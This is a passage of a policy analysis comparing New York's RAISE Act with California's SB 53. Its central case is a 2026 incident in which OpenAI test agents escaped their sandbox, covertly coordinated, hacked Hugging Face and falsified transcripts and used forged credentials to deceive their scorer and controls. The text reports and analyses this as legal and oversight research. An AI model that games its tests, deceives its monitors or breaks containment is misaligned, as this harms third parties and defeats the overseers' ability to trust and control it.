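| Who receives reports | The attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | An office in DFS |
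| Internal-use risk summaries | None | Every three months |
| Registration and fees | None | Required of large developers |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a developer | The attorney general could seek them | Not provided for |

Other safeguards in the June bill were dropped along with the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and let the attorney general see their safety protocols with almost no redactions. It also covered some smaller models that a developer had trained on the output of a frontier model.

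The final law did add some incidents. It covers the warehouse worker's broken arm, which the June bill probably would not have, because that injury is little evidence that a disaster with 100 victims is coming. The final law also extends the reporting duty to companies that have only started training their first frontier model.

Governor Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, she signed on condition that the legislature pass amendments it had agreed with her. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She said the law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark" while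 the federal government lagged behind, in a statement that appears in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

Her first objection is fair for some of the old categories. AI agents often take steps that no user asked for, and a developer would have struggled to decide which of these steps revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Her objection is weaker against reporting stolen weights, because a theft is a fairly definite event. The wish to match California explains that change better.

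New York may also have matched California because two states with nearly identical definitions are harder to criticize as inconsistent. Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In September 2026, a White House official still complained of a "patchwork of conflicting state laws", Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

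The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented the agreed version as a victory. Their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), argued that there might be little time to address severe risks and that technology companies had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. It listed what New York would add to California's protections, including the dedicated office, developer fees, the 72-hour deadline, the reasonable-belief trigger and higher fines for repeat violations. The deadline and the belief trigger carried over from the June bill. The release did not mention that the definition of an incident had narrowed.

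The June text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, on about 19 March 2026, but Hochul did not sign the amendment until 27 March. The broader reporting duty therefore seems to have technically been in force for about a week.

### Setting up the office

The act calls the body that receives reports "the office". Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and announced it in her 2026 State of the State address. In September she appointed its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to Spangler.

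WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a local radio station's account of the governor's announcement, reports that DFS staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. The state's technology office and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services were also involved, and more full-time staff were to join DIGIT over the following weeks and months.

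DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026 so that large developers could register before the act takes effect. Two days later, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on a small independent site, noted that the portal required a login and that the state had not named any registered company. The duty to publish a list of registered companies does not begin until January. DFS has announced that the public will be able to report incidents once the act is in force.

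On 17 November, a week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the act. Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that hiring was under way. James wrote in her weekly newsletter, *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026), that the unit is part of the Economic Justice Division and will work closely with her Bureau of Internet and Technology.

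StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that, besides the RAISE Act, the unit will help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and AI-generated intimate images. Those laws are likely to produce more complaints than a reporting duty with a high threshold, so the unit may have less time for frontier incidents.

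James's office also publicized a portal in September where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of a counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower chapter, but an employee who contacts the attorney general must still rely on other laws for protection from retaliation.

New York may revise the act soon after it takes effect. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits, more authority for regulators to examine how companies develop models, and possible limits on computing resources. Hochul has not committed to that plan, but she said on 24 November that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

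### Experience with cybersecurity notices

DFS supervises banks and insurers, but state officials defended giving it responsibility for AI safety by citing its experience with complex, high-risk industries, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1. The most relevant part of that experience is cybersecurity. A regulation known as Part 500 requires financial firms to notify DFS of serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. DFS has taken notices through an online portal since July 2017, according to *Discover the NEW online DFS Cybersecurity Reporting Portal*, a page by Digital Edge, a company that sells compliance services.

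The administrative side of DFS's cybersecurity reporting should carry over well to AI. DFS is used to handling first notices from companies that don't yet know what happened, and to keeping sensitive reports secure. DFS says on its cybersecurity page that investigating hundreds of incidents taught it how much organizations can do to protect themselves, and that it amended Part 500 in November 2023 as a result. DIGIT has the rulemaking power to do something similar for AI.

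DFS will probably have far fewer AI incidents to learn from than cybersecurity breaches at banks. Hundreds of breaches reveal common mistakes, but three or four AI incidents a year might have nothing in common. DFS has investigated many incidents, but that does not show how many firms reported late or not at all, which it would need to know to judge whether a 72-hour deadline works.

DFS also has less leverage over AI developers than over the firms that Part 500 covers. Those firms hold a license, charter or similar authorization under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. A bank has strong reasons to answer its supervisor's follow-up questions. An AI developer only has to register and pay its share, and the act gives DIGIT no way to revoke the registration. As the law firm Alston & Bird notes, the act extends the department's direct authority to large AI developers outside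 financial services, so many of them will have had little contact with it before.

DFS's existing technical knowledge will help more with some incidents than with others. The theft of weights in the example is close to what its cybersecurity staff already know, because the first questions are how the thieves got in and what they copied. To judge whether a model deceived its developer, and whether that made a catastrophe materially more likely, DIGIT will have to hire or borrow people who understand how AI models are trained and tested.

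DFS has one advantage over Cal OES. If a frontier model broke into a New York bank, the bank would notify DFS under Part 500, even if the model's developer had nothing to report under the RAISE Act because nobody was hurt. DIGIT could learn of some AI incidents from the victims this way, if the bank can tell that an AI model was responsible and the department's cybersecurity staff pass the notice on. The department already treats new models as relevant to banks' security. In September 2026, it told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful model could require them to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

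## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting threshold

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI models at OpenAI, without being told to, left an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this as the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and Cal OES took the view that SB 53 did not require a report.

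### From the test to Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company ran many copies of each as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in isolated environments with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement.

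Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, which the test should have prevented. From 8 July, some of them reached the internet through software flaws, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face in search of anything that would help them pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt were outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

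Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events and an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model. The company had already told law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July that this activity was probably connected to the intrusion, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI said in a technical report of 26 August that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

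OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again.

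### What Cal OES told the Assembly

Two Assembly committees had scheduled their 10 August hearing on AI and cybersecurity before the news broke. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told them that the state knew about this and similar incidents at other companies from voluntary public disclosure rather than mandatory reports. Bauer-Kahan then asked whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. Without saying whether it had, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the CalMatters transcript. He added that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. Since the incidents, it had also briefed developers on their duties, and it was writing procedures for handling serious reports.

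Snow did not say which of the four categories his office had considered. Bauer-Kahan's follow-up question mentioned the number of casualties and the $1 billion in damage, but not deception. The committees' background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California Assembly, 2026), described SB 53 as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that doesn't depend on harm.

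A Cal OES spokesperson later told Pho, for a Mission Local article published on 9 September, that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident falls outside the law. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to make binding interpretations, so only a court could decide whether OpenAI had to file a report.

### The three categories that require harm

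The category for model weights requires a death or bodily injury, so it does not apply, whatever the agents copied. 

The catastrophic risk category comes closer to covering the intrusion. Its list of relevant conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, demanded $100 million in computing power from OpenAI to strengthen his company's defenses, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. Even if the whole sum counted as damage, it would be a tenth of the threshold.

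Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its models, but John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that loss of control has technical and legal meanings. He said the relevant factors include whether a model was working toward the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. On that approach, a company could argue that agents trying to pass their test were overzealous rather than out of control. The argument makes no difference here, because loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, but it would matter a great deal if a similar event injured someone.

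The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have required a report, because financial loss was enough, and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and bring in forensic specialists.

### Deception, element by element

The remaining category is deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI article, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divided this category into elements and concluded that the incident might meet one or more of them, but less clearly all of them. They wrote in July, before the investigators published their findings about the logs.

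The first element requires that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had hidden anything. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task.

The findings of late August make this element much easier to meet. Summarizing the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reported that agents had falsified entries in more than 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of those examined, so that the record showed one command when the agent had run another. The falsifications investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice. Agents also edited some activity logs, but investigators did not see them alter the source of the transcripts.

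OpenAI's best answer is that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. They expected it to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", according to Greenblatt. A lawyer could argue that scoring a test is neither control nor monitoring.

This answer is not very convincing. If an employee falsified records to get past a company's automated audit, we would say the employee had deceived the company. SB 53 does not require a human victim or successful deception. People at OpenAI might also need to read the transcripts, which recorded what the agents had done.

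OpenAI's technical report describes another possible example. On 26 June, an agent used a forged credential to gain administrator rights over an internal service. Using a forged credential is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and the agent used this one directly against OpenAI's controls. But much hacking involves giving a computer false information, and if all of it counts as deception, the category covers far more than the legislature probably intended.

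SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running during the incident.

Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and, to their knowledge, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. Later findings support them. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to evade, so the test can hardly have been designed to elicit the evasion. The test measured skill at breaking into software, not honesty toward OpenAI, so it would not be enough for OpenAI to reply that it had told the models to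 exploit weaknesses and that fooling a scorer is one more exploit.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, and it still is. They argued that greater autonomy in hacking raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in capability. An intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

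The law requires deception "in a manner that demonstrates" an increased risk of catastrophe, and whether the incident qualifies depends largely on how that phrase is read. On a narrow reading, the deception alone must demonstrate the increased risk, and a few clumsy test falsifications do not. On a broader reading, the deception is considered together with the rest of the incident. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days, attacked a real company and worked on methods of falsifying their own records, all without their developer noticing. If the target had been a hospital network or an electricity grid, the result could plausibly have been a catastrophe.

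OpenAI called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", and one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, described it as a major warning shot. But a warning about where AI is heading doesn't necessarily show that a particular model has made a disaster materially more likely. OpenAI could also point out that it deliberately removed safeguards for the test and deactivated the prototype afterwards. SB 53 does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so it is unclear whether the comparison should be with the previous model, what the developer believed before the incident, or something else.

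The August findings therefore make a previously weak argument for reporting respectable. They nearly settle the first element and strengthen the case for the second, but they give less support to the third. Snow's conclusion remains defensible, although he reached it before the findings came out and neither he nor his office has publicly explained how the deception category applies. A cautious developer with the same facts would file a report anyway, because the four short items take little effort to write and SB 53 imposes no penalty for an unnecessary filing.

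### The same event in New York

If the intrusion happened again in January 2027, with the RAISE Act in force, it would be just as unclear whether it met New York's definition, which is identical to California's. The same would be true in Illinois, which Arnold and Llerena note also uses that definition. DIGIT, unlike Cal OES, could reduce the doubt by issuing a rule on what counts as deception or as a material increase in risk.

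In one respect, New York's act might cover less of the incident, because it requires a connection between the model and the state. GPT-5.6 Sol is sold in New York, but the investigators estimated that it accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, and the prototype accounted for nearly all the rest. If OpenAI built and ran the prototype entirely outside New York, it could argue that the act does not cover most of the incident.

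The broader New York bill of June 2025 would have made a report more likely, because OpenAI's controls failed and its models acted on their own. OpenAI could still have argued that the incident did not demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm.

### Knowing enough to owe a report

A developer does not have to report deception until it knows the facts that make an event count as deception. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because reports are meant to uncover such facts.

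By 20 July, OpenAI knew that its models had probably broken into Hugging Face. Finding out whether they had also falsified records required studying the agents' actions and written reasoning. The outside investigators first arrived on 29 July. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access.

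SB 53 required none of this work. Suppose another developer has the same incident, shuts down the test, repairs the flaw and never reads the transcripts. It doesn't learn of any deception, so it has nothing to report. A more conscientious developer creates a duty to report by reading everything. New York's reasonable-belief trigger would help with a company that sees the evidence and delays its conclusion, but not with one that never examines the evidence.

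The requirement that an incident show an increased risk of catastrophe makes the problem worse. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public could not yet answer, including how secure the test environment had been, what instructions and incentives the models had received, and how much the models differed from those on the market. Without answers, it is very hard to judge whether the incident met that requirement. Under the present definition, a developer has no duty to tell the state about such questions until it has resolved them.

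A better trigger would be an event that a company can recognize at once, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without authorization. OpenAI did not need an investigation to know that its models had entered computers without permission. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields and failures of security. Their principle is sensible, but as a legal test it would also leave a lot to the developer's judgment. A trigger based on unauthorized access is narrower and much easier to apply.

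### What a report would have told the state

If OpenAI had treated the event as a critical safety incident discovered on 20 July, its report to Cal OES would have been due on 4 August. Covino and colleagues observe that these state laws require little more than a summary, even when an incident triggers them. The comparison below assumes a report containing only the four required items.

| Subject | Four-item report | What OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed | What Wijk and colleagues found |
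|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Probably 11–13 July | Events from 8 May, detection on 19 July | A detailed sequence for 8–13 July |
| Why it qualifies | OpenAI's reasons for applying the deception category | Not addressed | Evidence of falsified logs and the agents' reasons for it |
| What happened | A few sentences | 41 servers and four code repositories, plus accounts on other services | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
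| Internal use | Yes | Mainly an unreleased prototype, with safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for about 5 percent of activity |
| Earlier warnings | Not required | Signs in May, an alert on 27 June, a compromise found on 5 July | Mostly out of scope |
| Repairs and prevention | Not required | A plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response | Out of scope |

The report would have included OpenAI's own explanation of how the incident fits the legal definition, which the public still lacks. On nearly everything else, it would have contained less information than the company's website.

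A report from OpenAI might also have contained a mistake. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. The investigators later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early explanations of complicated incidents often need correcting, but under SB 53 OpenAI could have left its original statement on file without correcting it.

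The outside investigation was also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. This left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs.

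OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions noted in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment. However, they acknowledged that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

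These limits matter most in judging what OpenAI should have done after the warnings in May and June. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly discussed the company's organizational failures. OpenAI's technical report does cover the missed warnings. It states, for example, that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board in early July. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

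Several of the questions that Covino and colleagues wanted Congress to ask go beyond the table, including how often OpenAI's models try to get around containment in other tests and whether the company uses the same versions of the models internally for other work. A state agency with the power to ask follow-up questions could put both to the company. Cal OES can also ask them, but it cannot require the company to answer.

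### Whether the threshold should be so high

Models misbehave in tests so often that a low reporting threshold could overwhelm Cal OES with reports. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most cheating in tests harms nobody, and an agency would learn little from reports of it. Bommasani and colleagues had warned California about this risk of over-reporting, and the Governor's budget proposed only two positions to handle the reports.

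A lower threshold need not include every attempt to cheat, though. Anthropic searched its own test logs and found only three intrusions into real organizations' systems. One company's logs don't show how many such cases there are across the industry, but a duty to report only such intrusions would probably produce a manageable number of reports. METR itself recommends that companies log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious ones in depth. A state could similarly require a short notice for many events and a full account for a few.

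The effect on testing is a more serious concern. Developers need to run difficult tests with safeguards removed to learn what their models can do. If a failed test leads to a report, bad publicity and perhaps a call from the attorney general, a company may choose easier tests. Lindsay told the Assembly that the lesson of the incident was safer testing and stronger defense, "not less testing".

But reporting that models escaped from a test is different from reporting that they did well on it. A law could exempt alarming test scores and still require a report when a test harms an outside company. That would give developers a reason to contain their tests properly, which is what Lindsay said he wanted. Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to protect rigorous testing. These include setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by testing less, and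 allowing some reports to be combined and anonymized. They would also allow more time to report non-emergencies, so that staff can deal with the incident first. This seems right for most incidents, although a company whose systems are under attack needs to be told immediately.

One could also argue that the existing channels worked. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, and OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. OpenAI then published a long technical report, and Bauer-Kahan herself thought its voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than anything SB 53 would have produced. As the table suggests, she was right about this case.

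The public learned so much about the intrusion because OpenAI chose to publish it. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was trying to find out who was responsible, so OpenAI might have found it hard to keep quiet. A developer whose models broke into a small company that never noticed would be under much less pressure to disclose it. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to mention it, and the state has no way of finding out. Delangue, of Hugging Face, wants disclosure to be mandatory. But a report to Cal OES would not have helped him identify his attacker sooner, because SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim.

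OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It has good reason to want its competitors to have the same reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, California's attorney general announced an investigation (Mission Local) and Alabama's subpoenaed the company (Axios). A competitor that had kept a similar incident secret would not have faced the investigation or the subpoena.

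## California's lawsuit against OpenAI: acting without an incident report

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, is the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53. He also enforces the state's general business laws, which apply to every company and have no reporting threshold, and he used those against OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation in early September 2026, about six weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. His office served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November.

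### From the investigation to the lawsuit

Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether other AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report.

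California Attorney General Bonta announced the subpoena around 1 October in his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which refers to "incidents" in the plural. More incidents had come to light by then. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It sent a notice when a model had got past an organization's security controls, might have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

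Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The announcement wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had released.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed its models' safeguards for testing, even though it knew they could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task. OpenAI then allegedly ran them in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. The complaint also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and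 missing signs that agents had already escaped.

Much of this was public before the investigation began. The most important new information came from Bonta, who said OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Lost control" may be Bonta's phrase rather than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's John Lindsay had told the Assembly in August that the term has technical and legal meanings.

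Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI's published account is that it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring. It would also matter under SB 53, because the reporting deadline runs from the developer's discovery of an incident.

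OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out his company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. In August the company had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' written reasoning (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

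Pusateri has a point about the other labs. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same business law. But private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property themselves, and they cannot collect civil penalties. The attorney general has neither restriction, and so far he has sued only OpenAI.

### The two legal claims

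The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the law, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public about robust monitoring and secure test environments that did not exist in the form OpenAI described.

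Bonta cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to show that the company understood the danger. OpenAI can cite the same warnings to argue that it never told the public its models were harmless. Bonta's claim is stronger where it concerns specific assurances about how the company ran its tests, because he can compare those assurances with the logs.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that lets officials stop an activity that endangers or disturbs many people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens critical infrastructure and anything else connected to the internet. This claim doesn't require a misleading statement, but OpenAI's lawyers can argue that no nuisance remains to be stopped, because the July attack directly harmed one company and OpenAI has deactivated the prototype responsible. The 80 other incidents are important to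 Bonta's case because they suggest a continuing danger.

California's attorney general wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and impose civil penalties, Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Boone adds that he also wants the company to give up any profits from practices he considers risky. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that, at his press conference, he compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies also may not test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people.

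### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, and Lecher, Boone and Barmann mention no SB 53 violation in their accounts of the suit. Bonta's main accusations do not depend on an SB 53 violation, but one could still serve as evidence for the unfair competition claim, because a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates some other law.

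Two of SB 53's provisions would fit those accusations fairly well. One prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. To use it, Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and overcome the good-faith exception. The other penalizes a large developer for not following its own published safety framework, so Bonta would have to show that the policies OpenAI broke were part of that framework.

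Even if he succeeded, SB 53 would allow only a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It does not provide for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, which is probably what he wants most. A claim that OpenAI had failed to file an incident report would have been even harder, because Cal OES had told the Assembly in August that the intrusion did not meet the threshold.

The general laws were therefore the sensible choice. However, nobody yet knows how a court would read "loss of control" or "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a case that does not depend on those terms is unlikely to settle their meaning.

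### The 2025 restructuring commitments

OpenAI had already needed the cooperation of Bonta's office when it reorganized its business in 2025, because the company began as a nonprofit and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets. After an investigation of about a year and a half, Bonta announced that he had won several concessions. OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks describes a binding agreement that also required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

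These commitments are more useful to the state than a promise on a company website because OpenAI made them to the official who could enforce them. If the committee never reviewed the July prototype, or reviewed it and ignored the risk of an escape, that would be a problem for the company even if no one was hurt. Much would depend on whether the agreement covers research prototypes or only models intended for release.

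However, Bonta's opening allegations concern assurances to users and the public, and he did not present the case as a breach of that agreement. The agreement seems to have mattered mainly because it had already given his office a channel to OpenAI and some knowledge of how the company was supposed to manage safety. The suit names both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

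California could not easily repeat this arrangement with other developers. Google and Meta were never charities, so they had no reason to negotiate safety commitments with the state's supervisor of charitable assets.

### What a subpoena can obtain

SB 53 gives the attorney general no investigative powers, but California's Government Code lets him demand documents, written answers and testimony when he investigates a possible violation of state law. If a company refuses, he can ask a court to enforce the demand.

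| | SB 53 incident report | Investigative subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The developer, by deciding that an event qualifies | The attorney general |
| Events it can cover | Four defined categories | Any event relevant to the investigation |
| What the state receives | Four short items | The records and answers it asks for, subject to legal objections |
| If the company does not cooperate | Cal OES cannot compel an answer | A court can order the company to comply |
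| Timing for the July intrusion | Due 4 August, if the event had qualified | Served about 30 September |

A subpoena could have obtained material that an incident report would not have to include: the May warnings about agents reaching the internet, the messages of the staff who let the test continue in June, and the contracts that limited what outside investigators could examine.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If those messages were some of the 100 notices to affected organizations, the recipients may know more about the incidents than the state does. Companies often contest broad subpoenas, and some of OpenAI's objections may be legitimate. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the material, because each side in a civil case can demand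 documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

A subpoena is also slow. This one came eight weeks after an incident report would have been due, which is too late if other companies need a warning about a flaw that agents are exploiting. The attorney general also cannot investigate an event he doesn't know about, and he knew about this one because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both announced it. A prompt report can therefore be very useful even with little detail, if the state can learn from it what to investigate.

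Once an investigation has started, though, it can uncover other incidents. Bonta began with one intrusion and learned of more than 80 losses of control. Under SB 53, OpenAI would not have had to report any of them as a loss of control unless it killed or injured someone.

### How a missing report could come to light

Cal OES has no inspectors who might find an event that a developer failed to report. The state depends on someone else to notice, and the people best placed to do so work for the developer.

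SB 53's whistleblower chapter suits this situation quite well. A protected employee who has reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated SB 53 can tell the attorney general, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The developer may not punish the employee or enforce a confidentiality agreement against the disclosure. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model deceived the company's monitoring system, but the legal department decides the event doesn't meet the threshold. If she reasonably thinks it does, she can take her evidence to the attorney general.

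If a company fires an employee who made a disclosure and she sues, she must first show that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can award her legal fees if she wins and can grant temporary relief while the case continues. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for concerns and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

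The chapter protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors. An engineer in another department who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report suspected violations to a government agency. Failing to report an event that is clearly below the reporting threshold is not a violation, so even a safety researcher would have to show that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

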